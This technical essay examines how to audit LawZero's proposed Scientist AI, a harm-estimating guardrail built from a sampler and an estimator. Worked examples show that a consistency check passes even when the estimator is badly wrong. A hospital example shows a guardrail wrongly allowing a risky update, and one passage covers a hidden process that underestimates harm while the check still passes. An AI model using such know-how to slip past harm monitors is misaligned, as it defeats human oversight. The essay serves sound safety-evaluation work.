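# Agreement with a learned likelihood estimator and accuracy about the world

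## The sampler, the estimator and the four distributions involved

Scientist AI is a proposed design for an AI system that explains observations and assigns probabilities to statements, without pursuing goals of its own. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the work on it at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in Montreal in June 2025. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a November 2026 article, describes the system's intended first use as a guardrail. It would estimate the probability that another AI system's action will cause harm and block the action if that probability crosses a threshold, so its reliability would be limited by the accuracy of its estimates.

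A system of this kind can be built from two trained neural networks. A sampler proposes hypotheses that might explain the data, and an estimator scores how probable the data would be if a given hypothesis were true. Anyone with access to both can check whether the sampler proposes hypotheses in the proportions that the estimator's scores imply. Passing this consistency check shows that the sampler agrees with the estimator, but not that the estimator's scores are right. Most of the difficulty in judging such a system is in determining whether they are.

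### Bayes' rule and amortised inference

A hypothesis is a candidate account of how the data came about. It may be as small as "the sprinkler ran last night" or as large as a causal theory linking hundreds of quantities. Every hypothesis has a prior probability, the weight it carries before anyone looks at the data. Its likelihood is the probability that these data would turn up if the hypothesis were true. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the products so that they add up to one. The result is the posterior, the weight of each hypothesis once the data are in:

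posterior(h) = P0(h) × L(D | h) ÷ Σ [P0(h′) × L(D | h′)]

Here h is the hypothesis, D the data, P0 the prior and L the likelihood. The sum runs over every hypothesis h′ under consideration.

Suppose a lawn is soaked in the morning, and the possible explanations are rain, the sprinkler, or dew alone. Their priors are 0.20, 0.10 and 0.70, and the probabilities of a soaked lawn under each are 0.90, 0.80 and 0.05. The products are 0.180, 0.080 and 0.035, which add up to 0.295, so the posteriors are about 61%, 27% and 12%. Dew has the highest prior but the lowest posterior, because it rarely soaks a lawn.

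*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives a Scientist AI a prior over theories that falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to state a theory in some chosen language. If each extra bit halves the prior, a theory ten bits longer than its rival must make the data 1,024 times as probable to reach the same posterior probability. The paper leaves the choice of language open.

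With three hypotheses, Bayes' rule takes three multiplications. But if each theory answers 100 yes-or-no questions, there are 2^100 possible theories (more than 10^30), and the sum in Bayes' rule covers them all. The likelihood itself contains another sum. "It rained" leaves open how long it rained, how well the lawn drains, and whether somebody also ran the sprinkler. To find the probability of a soaked lawn given rain, one has to sum over all the combinations of these unstated circumstances, which statisticians call marginalisation. This sum can also involve exponentially many combinations.

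The older way to avoid computing these sums is Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that move from one hypothesis to another and visit each roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. Bengio and colleagues consider these methods too slow and inaccurate for this purpose, in part because they tend to stay near one cluster of good hypotheses and seldom cross to another. They prefer amortised inference, in which a developer does most of the computation once, by training a neural network to draw hypotheses directly, and each later draw takes little computation.

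One can train a network towards a distribution whose denominator nobody can compute, because the denominator is the same for every hypothesis and cancels in any ratio of probabilities. If prior times likelihood is three times as large for one hypothesis as for another, a correct sampler draws the first three times as often. *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* (2026) describes the general task of drawing each object x with probability R(x)/Z, where R is a positive reward that one can evaluate and Z is an unknown total. If R is prior times likelihood, the draws come from the posterior.

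Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, are the best-known samplers of this type. They build an object piece by piece, and training adjusts the choice at each step so that finished objects appear in proportion to their rewards. The training loss is zero only when the sampler matches its target. In practice the loss doesn't reach zero, and Bengio and colleagues describe two ways the sampler can go wrong. It may miss a cluster of good hypotheses because training never found it, or it may find the cluster but weight the hypotheses within it incorrectly.

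### The 2025 and 2026 designs

The 2025 paper divides the Scientist AI into a world model and an inference machine. The world model samples theories roughly in proportion to prior times likelihood. Each sample is a fragment of a causal theory, made up of some statements about the world, their truth values, and which of them cause which. The inference machine answers questions of the form "given X, how probable is Y?" Ideally it would average the probability of Y given X under every theory, weighted by each theory's posterior. Nobody can list all theories, so a neural network learns to approximate the average, and it can learn largely from synthetic cases that the world model generates. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the division with Go, which has rules that fit on a page but takes a large network to play well. They expect a modest amount of real data to be enough to find the rules of the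 world, with computation supplying the rest.

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides the work differently, between a generator and an estimator. The generator explores hypotheses and writes arguments. The design tolerates misleading arguments because nothing the generator produces takes effect without the estimator's approval. The estimator only outputs probabilities, and it alone has to be neutral. The arrangement borrows from the theory of proof systems in computer science, where a limited but trustworthy verifier can make good use of advice from a powerful, untrusted prover.

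*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this second design. A Predictor takes a question y and a context x and returns a probability, Q(y | x). It is trained on data that attribute claims to their sources, and its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. An Explainer proposes further statements that bear on the question. The Predictor assigns probabilities to those statements, and averaging over several sets of them gives a more considered answer than its first response. In the paper's example, a good proof sketch can justify more confidence in a mathematical conjecture than a direct guess would, if the Predictor rates the sketch's steps as probable.

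The two designs differ in which network represents the posterior. In the 2025 design, the world model's draws represent it, so a theory that appears twice as often is twice as probable. In the 2026 design, all the probabilities come from the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues call the Explainer a computational device, "not an independent source of truth". It is defined to produce statements relevant to the query, in no set proportions, so how often a statement appears does not indicate its probability. The consistency check can therefore be applied to the 2025 world model unchanged, but to apply it to an Explainer, a developer would first have to specify how often each proposal should appear. The 2025 world model also writes out the causal theory, while in the 2026 design much of it stays implicit in the estimator until the generator's questions make parts of it explicit.

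In the 2025 design, the prior follows a formula and the likelihood is a mathematical fact about a theory and some data. Theories and data each mention only some aspects of the world, however, so the likelihood requires a marginalisation that nobody can carry out exactly. Bengio and colleagues remark in Section 3.5.3, on computational cost, that in practice the inference machine itself may supply an estimate. In that case, the sampler learns its proportions from another learned network's scores, and checking one against the other compares two learned objects rather than testing the sampler against an outside standard.

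The same passage predicts that the inference machine will tend to underestimate the likelihood of the data under theories whose consequences take a lot of computation to work out, so these theories lose posterior weight. For large molecules, the equations of quantum physics would lose weight to the approximations of chemistry. The passage describes this bias as useful because it favours theories that yield answers on the available computers, and for many purposes that is probably right. The bias is still a systematic departure from the exact posterior, and a well-trained sampler will reproduce it.

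### Four distributions and three gaps

The setup involves four probability distributions, described here in order from what the system produces to what is true of the world.

The first is q, the proportions in which the sampler draws hypotheses given the data. Anyone can observe it by drawing many times.

The next distribution, p̂, is the estimator's posterior, which Bayes' rule gives when the estimator's score L̂ replaces the likelihood L. Its denominator is infeasible to compute when there are many hypotheses, but the ratio between the posterior probabilities of any two hypotheses depends only on their priors and scores.

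Pn is the exact posterior after n observations. It uses the same prior and the same data, with every likelihood correct. It is mathematically well defined, but nobody can calculate it outside small problems.

Last is P*, the world distribution: the unknown true probabilities that govern what happens and what gets observed.

In the lawn example, suppose the estimator makes one mistake, putting the probability of a soaked lawn after a night of sprinkling at 0.10 when the correct value is 0.80.

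| Hypothesis | Prior | Correct likelihood | Pn | Estimator's likelihood | p̂ | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It rained | 0.20 | 0.90 | 61% | 0.90 | 80% | 79% |
| The sprinkler ran | 0.10 | 0.80 | 27% | 0.10 | 4% | 5% |
| Only dew fell | 0.70 | 0.05 | 12% | 0.05 | 16% | 16% |

The gap between q and p̂ is the sampler's error, which is about one percentage point in the table. Faithfulness here means how close q is to p̂, and the consistency check measures it using only q, the prior and the estimator.

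The difference between p̂ and Pn comes from the estimator's error. The sprinkler gets 4% instead of 27%, and because the weights must add up to one, this one bad score also inflates the weights of the other two hypotheses. The error matters only if it changes the ratios between the likelihoods. If the estimator had halved all three, the factor would have cancelled and p̂ would equal Pn.

The gap between Pn and P* would remain even if both networks were perfect. Suppose a water pipe burst under the lawn. Then no hypothesis on the list is true, which is called misspecification, and an exact calculation still gives rain a probability of 61%. Scarce data or a poor prior can cause the same gap. Measuring it takes another step, because the posterior assigns probabilities to hypotheses, but we observe events. Each hypothesis implies a probability for an event, such as a soaked lawn tomorrow. Averaging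 these probabilities, weighted by the posterior, gives a prediction that we can compare with what happens.

Bengio and colleagues handle the last two gaps largely by assumption in their 2026 paper. They assume that at least one theory the system can express describes the world correctly, and that the data become more and more informative about it as they grow. They also assume that, with more training, the Predictor's answers approach Pn on the questions that come up in use. They leave it to future work to quantify how far a network with limited computing remains from Pn. Their safety theorem holds relative to Pn, and they write that the theorems do not settle the separate question of whether Pn itself accounts for the relevant hazards.

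They call a Predictor honest when it approximates Pn, and accurate when it approaches Pn, reads statements as intended and avoids confidence that Pn does not support. These terms can mislead a reader, because a Predictor could be honest and accurate in these senses and still be wrong about the world. They acknowledge that Pn can be mistaken. From here on, accuracy has its everyday meaning of closeness to P*.

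The claim that a Scientist AI's q matches p̂ therefore needs separate support from the claim that p̂ is correct. Evidence that q matches p̂ can come entirely from inside the system. The correctness of p̂ depends on both the estimator's error and any difference between the exact posterior and the world. Backing that claim requires outside evidence, such as an independently calculated likelihood or a record of what happened. In the lawn example, q very nearly matches p̂, but p̂ is badly wrong.

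### Running systems by late 2026

GFlowNets are samplers of the required type, and *Path-dependent Discrete Amortized Inference* (2026) lists applications in molecule discovery, the reconstruction of evolutionary trees, structure learning and the fine-tuning of language models. Structure learning is the closest of these to world modelling, because the sampler draws graphs showing which variables cause which. Bengio and colleagues cite work by Deleu and colleagues (2022, 2023) as demonstrating that such samples can approximate a posterior over causal models. They add that the methods had so far handled only theories about narrow domains, which were short enough for a network much smaller than a leading language model to generate.

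Other versions use ordinary language. *GFlowPO* (2026) mentions applications to mathematical reasoning and to red-teaming, the search for prompts that make a model misbehave. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought for Visual Reasoning* (2025), the data are a question about an image and its answer, and the hypotheses are chains of reasoning that could connect them. A network learns to generate chains in proportion to prior times likelihood, whose total over all chains is unknown. The original training objective needed a score for every token, or word fragment. The paper describes this as infeasible for chains thousands of tokens long, so it modifies the method.

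There are designs and plans for the complete Scientist AI. Fornasiere and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that work was under way, with tests of each component at increasing scales. Bengio's invited talk at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, covered design requirements, and the abstract of *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI* mentions no experiments. In July, LawZero called its formal paper a "mathematical framework" in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing from the chip maker NVIDIA to train and evaluate core components at scale. According to Be Giant, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

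The one empirical paper on LawZero's *Research* page in late November 2026 concerns what existing language models can detect about their own processing. When the internal activations of Llama, Olmo and Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion parameters were disturbed while the models processed a chosen sentence, they could identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. The experiment involves no sampler of hypotheses. LawZero does not appear to have published results from a trained generator and estimator working together by that date, or a consistency check on such a pair. A missing entry on the page is only weak evidence of this, since the page also omits LawZero's own formal paper of July.

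## What passing the consistency check establishes

A sampler agrees with its estimator when it draws every hypothesis in proportion to prior times estimated likelihood. Logarithms turn that multiplication into addition, which gives an auditor a simple quantity to compute for each hypothesis h:

c(h) = log q(h) − log P0(h) − log L̂(D | h)

The sampler passes if c(h) has the same value for every hypothesis. A hypothesis's residual is the amount by which its c(h) differs from that shared value, so in a perfect pass every residual is zero. The auditor doesn't need to know the shared value in advance and can compare hypotheses with one another instead.

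Developers of GFlowNets already train on a quantity of this kind. *Rethinking GFlowNet Training* (2026) describes the method: write the condition for a correct sampler as a log-ratio that is zero exactly when the condition holds, then square it to get a loss. The usual condition concerns trajectories, the sequences of steps by which a sampler builds an object, because one object can often arise in several ways. A sampler can draw a causal graph with three arrows in six different orders, and q(h) is the total probability of all six. For large objects this total is infeasible to compute, as *Avoid What You Know* (2026) points out. The trajectory balance condition gets round the problem with a further set of probabilities, P_B, for which trajectory led to a given finished object:

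Z × P_F(τ) = R(x) × P_B(τ | x)

The equation Z × P_F(τ) = R(x) × P_B(τ | x) must hold for every trajectory τ that ends in object x. Here P_F(τ) is the probability that the sampler follows τ, P_B(τ | x) is the backward probability of τ given x, R(x) is the reward, and Z is a learned constant. Summing both sides over all trajectories that end in x gives Z × q(x) = R(x), where q(x) is the probability that the sampler produces x, because the P_B terms sum to one. When the reward is the prior times the estimated likelihood, this is the consistency check. A sampler that writes each hypothesis as text from left to right has only one trajectory per text, so an auditor can compute c(h) directly.

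### Why a wrong estimator can pass

Suppose the prior and the estimator's likelihood are positive for every hypothesis, and the sum of their products, Ẑ = Σ P0(h) × L̂(D | h), is finite. Divide each product by Ẑ. The results are positive and add up to one, so they form a distribution that a sampler could draw from, namely the estimator's posterior p̂. For a sampler with q = p̂,

c(h) = log [P0(h) × L̂(D | h) ÷ Ẑ] − log P0(h) − log L̂(D | h) = −log Ẑ

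which is the same for every h. No other sampler passes. If c(h) equals some constant c everywhere, then q(h) = e^c × P0(h) × L̂(D | h), and because q must add up to one, e^c can only be 1/Ẑ.

This argument does not use the true likelihood L, so exactly one sampler has zero residuals even if L̂ is wrong by a factor of eight million, on one hypothesis or on all of them. The finiteness condition excludes very little. When the data are discrete, an estimated likelihood is a probability of at most 1, so Ẑ is also at most 1.

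The theorems about GFlowNets have the same form. *Trajectory balance* (2022) starts from a supplied reward function, which can be any nonnegative function that is not zero everywhere. Under the guarantees it cites, a sampler at the global minimum of the loss draws from the distribution defined by that function, provided that training can reach every part of the space. *Avoid What You Know* describes a zero-loss sampler as matching the "true reward", but "true" here means the function the developer supplied. In a Scientist AI, this function can contain a learned network's estimate, and the theorems apply whether that estimate is good or bad.

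### Three theories and a guardrail

Suppose an AI agent is about to install an update on a hospital's computer network, and a guardrail blocks any action whose estimated probability of harm is above 0.10. Three theories of how the network is wired fit the traffic logs to different degrees and imply different probabilities that the update will cause an outage.

| Theory | Prior | True likelihood | Exact posterior | Estimated likelihood | Estimator's posterior | Probability of harm |
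|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.238 | 0.02 | 0.476 | 0.01 |
| T2 | 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.571 | 0.01 | 0.143 | 0.30 |
| T3 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.190 | 0.04 | 0.381 | 0.05 |

With the true likelihoods, the products of prior and likelihood are 0.010, 0.024 and 0.008, which add up to 0.042. T2 therefore has a posterior probability of 0.571. The overall probability of harm is 0.238 × 0.01 + 0.571 × 0.30 + 0.190 × 0.05, or 0.183, and the guardrail blocks the update.

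Now suppose the estimator makes one mistake and gives T2 a likelihood of 0.01 instead of 0.08. The products become 0.010, 0.003 and 0.008, which sum to 0.021. The posterior probability of T2 drops to 0.143 and the probability of harm to 0.067, so the guardrail allows the update.

A sampler that draws the theories in these proportions passes the check perfectly, because c(h) is −log 0.021, or about 3.86 in natural logarithms, for all three theories. With the correct likelihoods and a matching sampler, c(h) would have been 3.17, but an auditor could recognise 3.86 as wrong only by knowing independently how probable the traffic logs were, averaged over all the theories. Since the residuals are all zero, a developer who based a safety margin on their size would add no margin.

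The mistake could be much larger. For any positive distribution over the three theories, we can construct an estimator that makes it pass by dividing the chosen weights by the priors and scaling the results so that none exceeds 1. For example, estimated likelihoods of 0.0198 for T1, 0.00017 for T2 and 0.00025 for T3 give T1 a probability of 99%. The matching sampler again has zero residuals, and the probability of harm is about 0.012.

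### When more agreement means less accuracy

Suppose the developer had stopped training early, when the sampler's weights for T1, T2 and T3 were 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25. This sampler clearly fails the check against the mistaken estimator. The values of c(h) are 3.40, 5.01 and 3.44, so the sampler draws T2 far more often than the estimator's scores imply. But its probability of harm, 0.15, is much closer to the exact posterior's 0.183 than the fully trained sampler's 0.067 is, and the guardrail would block the update.

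If further training moved the weights in a straight line from there to the estimator's posterior, the probability of harm would fall steadily and cross the guardrail's threshold about 60% of the way along. After that point, the system would allow the update, while every consistency measurement kept improving.

An undertrained sampler is not generally safer. It could equally have had weights of 0.70, 0.05 and 0.25, which give a probability of harm of 0.035. When the estimator is wrong, the distance between sampler and estimator doesn't indicate how far either is from the truth.

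This qualifies a claim that Bengio and colleagues make in their 2025 Scientist AI proposal. They argue that because the training data are synthetic, computing is the only limit on how well their networks can be trained, so more computing brings more trustworthy answers. For the sampler alone, more computing brings a closer match to p̂. The answers become more trustworthy only if the extra computing also improves the estimator. It might, since a developer can simulate data from a theory and use them to teach the estimator how probable such data are under that theory. But if the sampler chooses which theories to simulate, an estimator that undervalues T2 will get few examples from T2, and the error may persist.

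Bengio and colleagues set a stricter condition in the 2026 paper, requiring a training objective that is zero only when the Predictor's answers match the exact posterior's on every question in a fixed family. A loss computed from q, the prior and L̂ is zero when q equals p̂, so it can meet an equivalent condition for the sampler only if L̂ is already correct up to a common factor. A developer who reports a low consistency loss has therefore not shown that the system is close to the target in LawZero's theorems.

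### How the errors add up

Let E be an event, such as an outage. Write q(E) for the probability of E that comes from averaging the theories' predictions with the sampler's weights, and define p̂(E) and Pn(E) in the same way. P*(E) is the true probability. By the triangle inequality, the distance between two numbers is never more than the total length of a route through other numbers, so

|q(E) − P*(E)| ≤ |q(E) − p̂(E)| + |p̂(E) − Pn(E)| + |Pn(E) − P*(E)|

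The terms on the right are the sampler's error, the estimator's error, and the gap between the exact posterior and the world. The consistency check can bound the sampler's error but provides no information about the other two terms. If a network also estimates how probable the event is under each theory, its errors count as part of the estimator's error.

Suppose T2 is the correct theory, so the true probability of an outage is 0.30. The fully trained sampler has zero error, the estimator's error is 0.117, and the gap between the exact posterior and the world also happens to be 0.117. The actual error reaches the bound of about 0.23 because both mistakes make the outage look less likely than it is.

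The half-trained sampler adds an error of 0.084, which raises the bound to about 0.32. Its actual error is 0.15, because its excess weight on T2 offsets part of the estimator's mistake. Further training would lower the bound and raise the actual error, both to 0.23. The bound can fall while the actual error rises because the inequality gives the worst case, in which all the errors point the same way.

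Errors can also cancel. If T3 were correct, the true probability would be 0.05, and the fully trained sampler's 0.067 would be off by less than two percentage points, even though the estimator's error would still be 0.117. The forecast would be good only by accident and would give a misleading impression of the estimator.

### What a pass is worth

Trained networks don't reach residuals of exactly zero, so an auditor needs to know what small ones imply. Apart from a constant, c(h) is the logarithm of q(h)/p̂(h), so its spread (the largest value minus the smallest) measures how much this ratio varies. The ratio can't be above 1 everywhere or below 1 everywhere, because both distributions add up to one. If the spread over all hypotheses is ε, every ratio therefore lies between e^−ε and e^ε, and the probabilities that q and p̂ give to any event differ by at most (e^ε − 1)/2. A spread of 0.05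 keeps this difference below 2.6 percentage points.

On the hypotheses tested, a pass rules out a sampler with a bias of its own, separate from any error in the estimator. If the estimator were correct but the sampler had learned to undersample theories under which an action looks dangerous, drawing T2 14% of the time instead of 57%, then c(T2) would be about 2.08 lower than c(T1) and c(T3), a large and obvious failure. To pass, a sampler has to give dangerous theories all the weight that the estimator's scores imply, relative to the other theories in the test.

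A pass also makes later evidence easier to interpret. If the sampler follows the estimator's posterior closely, its draws can stand in for that posterior. When the system then gives a bad forecast, the developer can look for the cause in the estimator, the prior or the data rather than in the sampler.

These benefits depend on which hypotheses the auditor tests. *Rethinking GFlowNet Training* notes that there can be too many trajectories to evaluate the loss on all of them, so developers use a sample, and the current sampler usually influences which trajectories they try. An auditor who tests 3,000 independent draws from the sampler and finds only small residuals can be 95% confident that larger ones occur in less than about 0.1% of its draws. This gives no assurance about hypotheses that the sampler never draws. *Boosted GFlowNets* (2025) makes the guarantee conditional on training that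 covers all valid trajectories. A sampler that had missed T2 altogether could still show equal values of c for T1 and T3. Passing the check is also weaker evidence if the sampler and estimator were trained jointly, because the residuals can shrink when the estimator moves towards the sampler.

By Bayes' rule, a pass should raise one's confidence in the estimator only if systems with accurate estimators pass more often than systems with inaccurate ones. Suppose an auditor initially thinks the estimator is 70% likely to be accurate. If a system passes 95% of the time whether or not its estimator is accurate, a pass leaves the figure at 70%. A pass could raise it slightly if some kinds of error are hard for a sampler to learn. Random noise in the estimator's scores might be one such kind, since the sampler would have to reproduce an irregular pattern. If systems with inaccurate estimators passed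 only 80% of the time, a pass would raise the 70% to about 73%. A smooth, systematic error is probably no harder to learn than the truth, so I would expect no gain for errors of that kind.

In the 2026 design that Fornasiere and colleagues describe, only the estimator has to be neutral, so the check covers the less critical part of the system, the sampler. Bengio and colleagues consider whether the trained weights could contain a hidden process that gives plausible explanations while underestimating harm on many related questions. They classify such a process as a deviation of the Predictor from the exact posterior, so it counts as estimator error. A sampler that faithfully followed this estimator would pass the check despite the underestimated harm.

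### What a failure leaves open

A failure shows that the sampler and the estimator disagree, but not which of them is at fault. In the three-theory example, there are two possible sets of sampler weights, the exact posterior and the distorted one, and two possible likelihoods for T2. They combine as follows:

| Sampler's weights (T1, T2, T3) | Estimated likelihood of T2 | c(T2) relative to the others | Check | Probability of harm |
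|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.238, 0.571, 0.190 | 0.08 (correct) | Equal | Pass | 0.183 |
| 0.238, 0.571, 0.190 | 0.01 (wrong) | 2.08 higher | Fail | 0.183 |
| 0.476, 0.143, 0.381 | 0.08 (correct) | 2.08 lower | Fail | 0.067 |
| 0.476, 0.143, 0.381 | 0.01 (wrong) | Equal | Pass | 0.067 |

Both failures have a magnitude of 2.08, the natural logarithm of the eightfold error. The sign shows only whether the sampler gives T2 more or less weight than the estimator does. An auditor who sees a failure and knows nothing else about the two networks can't tell whether the guardrail is using the right probability of harm.

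When the check fails, it is better to use the residuals to find the hypotheses on which the networks disagree most, and to work out the likelihood of those hypotheses by an independent method, before changing either network. Training the sampler for longer helps if the sampler is at fault, but if the sampler already has the exact posterior and the estimator is wrong, more training replaces a correct answer with an incorrect one and makes the check pass.

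The following table lists the main ways in which such a system can go wrong, and the kind of evidence that would reveal each.

| Failure | Does the check catch it? | Evidence that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The sampler draws a hypothesis too often or too rarely, given the estimator's scores | Yes, if the test includes that hypothesis | The residuals themselves |
| The sampler never proposes a whole group of good hypotheses | No, if the test hypotheses come from the sampler | Hypotheses from other sources, such as published theories or a separate search |
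| The sampler and the estimator drift towards a shared error during joint training | No | Comparison with an estimator trained separately, or with known likelihoods |
| The estimator gives some hypotheses the wrong likelihood | No | Problems small enough to calculate the right likelihood |
| The estimator is accurate on ordinary hypotheses but overrates unusual ones that the sampler finds | No | Independent scoring of the hypotheses that the sampler draws most often |
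| The estimator multiplies every likelihood by the same factor | No, but the posterior is unaffected | None needed for the posterior |
| The prior is poor, the data are too few, or no available hypothesis is true | No | Forecasts compared with what happens |
| A statement means something different to the system than to its reader | No | Paraphrases, translations and contradictions of the same statement |
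| The estimator's errors together favour one outcome | No | Tests of whether errors across many questions point towards the same outcome |

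## Testing the estimator where the right likelihood can be computed

In the hospital example, the estimator put T2's likelihood at 0.01 instead of 0.08. An auditor who calculated that likelihood by another method would find the mistake. Other methods exist mainly for small or formal problems. Where one exists, an auditor can use it to measure how far the estimator's posterior p̂ is from the exact posterior Pn.

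### Exact enumeration

For each hypothesis, the auditor compares the estimator's score with the correct likelihood:

d(h) = log L̂(D | h) − log L(D | h)

For T2, d is −2.08, the logarithm of the eightfold error, and for T1 and T3 it is zero.

The auditor has to recalculate at least two likelihoods, not just the one for T2, because a factor common to all three cancels and only differences in d between hypotheses matter. A small spread in d over all hypotheses limits the gap between p̂ and Pn, just as small residuals in the consistency check limit the gap between q and p̂.

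If there are few enough hypotheses to list, the auditor can compute Pn exactly by multiplying each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood and adding up the products. Deleu, Góis and colleagues did this in *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (2022) to test a GFlowNet that samples graphs whose arrows show which variables depend on which. They generated 20 random graphs over five variables and simulated 100 observations from each. For each dataset, they scored all 29,281 possible graphs without loops and rescaled the scores to add up to one. The trained sampler's probabilities correlated strongly with these exact ones for all three kinds of feature they compared: an arrow between two variables, a directed path between them, and whether one belongs to the small set that screens the other off from the rest of the graph.

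This is good evidence about the sampler, but correlation can miss large errors. A sampler that gave every arrow half its correct probability would still have a correlation of 1. An auditor whose guardrail has a threshold of 0.10 would also want to know the average and largest differences between the sampler's probabilities and the correct ones.

The experiment computed the likelihood with a formula, the BGe score, instead of a learned estimator. The score applies to graphs with linear links and Gaussian noise, and it averages over the unknown strengths of the links. The reward was the prior times this score, so p̂ equaled Pn from the start and the comparison measured only the sampler's error. To test an estimator, a developer could train the sampler on a network's scores and keep the formula for checking the results. Comparing p̂ with Pn would then measure the estimator's error. The list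 of graphs is complete, so the auditor would also notice any group of good hypotheses that the sampler never draws.

Listing every graph soon becomes impossible as variables are added, and Deleu and colleagues put the limit at five. Six variables allow 3,781,503 graphs, and ten allow more than 4 × 10^18. For somewhat larger problems, dynamic programming can give the exact probability of each arrow without listing the graphs, by reusing the answers to overlapping subproblems.

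Deleu and colleagues cite an exact posterior that Eaton and Murphy calculated from 5,400 measurements of 11 proteins in immune cells. Each method was scored on how well its arrow probabilities picked out the arrows of a reference graph from earlier biological work, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The exact posterior scored 0.816, the GFlowNet 0.700 and a Markov chain sampler 0.665. The reference graph may be incomplete, and the score doesn't directly measure distance from Pn. But if both calculations used the same prior and data, a sampler that matched the exact posterior would have matched its score too. The close agreement on five variables therefore seems not to have held for eleven.

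### Simulation-based calibration

Sometimes nobody can sum over a theory's unstated details, but a computer can simulate the theory. If the traffic logs in the hospital example amount to one recognisable pattern, the auditor could run 10,000 simulations of T2 and count how often the pattern appears. A likelihood of 0.08 would produce about 800 appearances, and a likelihood of 0.01 about 100. This works only because the pattern is coarse. A simulation would almost never reproduce a complete day of logs exactly, so the count would be zero under every theory.

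Simulation-based calibration avoids the problem by testing the system's inferences instead of its likelihoods. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) presents it as a procedure for any algorithm that can draw from a posterior. Suppose each hypothesis is a possible failure rate for a machine. The auditor draws a rate from the prior, simulates data with it, and gives the system only the data. The system returns 99 draws from its posterior, and the auditor counts how many fall below the rate that produced the data. The auditor repeats this many times with new rates.

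Given the simulated data, the rate that produced them is a draw from the exact posterior. If the system's 99 draws also come from the exact posterior, all 100 numbers have the same distribution, so the original rate is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks when they are ranked by size. Over many rounds, a histogram of its rank should be flat. If the original rate tends to rank near the top, the system is underestimating failure rates. If it ranks near both the top and the bottom too often, the system's posterior is too narrow.

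Theories such as T1, T2 and T3 have no natural order, so the auditor must turn each into a number, such as the probability of harm it implies. The choice of number determines which errors the test can find. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, point out that earlier versions of the test could never detect some large classes of error. A system that ignored the data and always returned the prior would pass, because the original hypotheses also come from the prior. Their remedy is to rank quantities that depend on the data as well as the hypothesis, especially the likelihood. The auditor can use the estimator's own score for this, even if the score is wrong, because the ranks of any such quantity should be uniform when the posterior is exact.

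#### Why the simulator must be independent

The procedure compares the system with whatever generated the data. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) describes it using two models, one that simulates the data and one that the system fits to them. The ranks are uniform if the models are identical and the system fits exactly. Testing an estimator requires simulated data from a source other than that estimator, because otherwise the two models are identical by construction.

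In the hospital example, suppose the auditor runs 100,000 rounds, choosing theories in proportion to their priors, and looks at the rounds where the observed traffic pattern appears.

| Theory | Rounds | Pattern appears (independent simulator) | Pattern appears (data simulated from the estimator) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| T2 | 30,000 | 2,400 | 300 |
| T3 | 20,000 | 800 | 800 |
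| T2's share of the appearances | | 57% | 14% |
| The system's probability for T2 | | 14% | 14% |

When the data come from an independent simulator, T2 is the source of the pattern four times as often as the system predicts, even though the system appears perfectly calibrated on data from the estimator. If the sampler has already passed the consistency check and the simulator is right, the auditor can attribute a failure on the simulator's data to the estimator.

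In Bengio and colleagues' 2026 design, a causal model is a computer program that computes each variable from its causes and random noise. A theory in this form can be simulated by running the program, without the estimator. A hypothesis in prose first has to be translated into a program. If a language model trained on much the same text as the estimator writes that program, the two may share a misconception, in which case the test will understate the estimator's error.

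#### Errors that disappear in the average

The ordinary test averages over all the data possible under the prior, so an error that affects only a few datasets can go undetected. In the example, the pattern appears in only 4.2% of rounds. In 500 rounds with the independent simulator, T2 would generate the data about 150 times, and the system's probabilities for T2 would add up to about 148. The expected discrepancy of 2 is far smaller than the random variation of about 10. In the roughly 21 rounds that show the pattern, however, T2 would generate the data about 12 times, while the system's probabilities for T2 would add up to 3. An auditor who looked only at those rounds would easily find the error, but realistic datasets are too detailed to recur, so an auditor usually can't pick out matching rounds.

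Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior SBC*, focus the test on the observed data. The auditor draws a hypothesis from the system's posterior given the real data and simulates a second dataset from that hypothesis. The system then produces a new posterior from both datasets, and the auditor ranks the original hypothesis among draws from the new posterior.

One case study used neural networks that, like the sampler in a Scientist AI, learn to draw from a posterior directly. The networks inferred the parameters of two models of human decision-making that combine people's choices with brain measurements. The networks for both models passed the ordinary test. On real data, the new test showed minor miscalibration for the first model on one of two datasets. For the second model, it showed very poor calibration on both datasets in the parameter for the average time people take to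 encode what they see. For a model of hare and lynx populations, by contrast, the ordinary test indicated a possible problem that was absent near the real data.

Säilynoja and colleagues think a biased inference is very unlikely to stay consistent as more data arrive. That is plausible for the failures they mainly study, in which an algorithm has the right likelihood but explores the posterior badly. They also expect the test to reveal a numerical error that distorts the likelihood itself. This is more doubtful, because a system that applies the same wrong likelihood every time still obeys Bayes' rule. If that likelihood also generates the second dataset, the ranks will be uniform.

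Even an independent simulator exposes such an error only if the estimator repeats it on the new data. Suppose the auditor starts from the mistaken posterior in the hospital example, and the second dataset shows the same traffic pattern. T2 would be the source 32% of the time, but the system would give it a probability of 5% and clearly fail the test. If the estimator had misjudged only the original logs and scored all the simulated ones correctly, the system would pass, but its original 14% for T2 would still be wrong.

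### Coherence tests

An auditor can also ask a system several logically related questions and check whether its probabilities are consistent. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to one. Two wordings of the same question should get the same answer. The probability of A times the probability of B given A should equal the probability of A and B, by the chain rule. These tests don't require knowing the right answer, so an auditor can apply them to subjects where enumeration and simulation are impossible.

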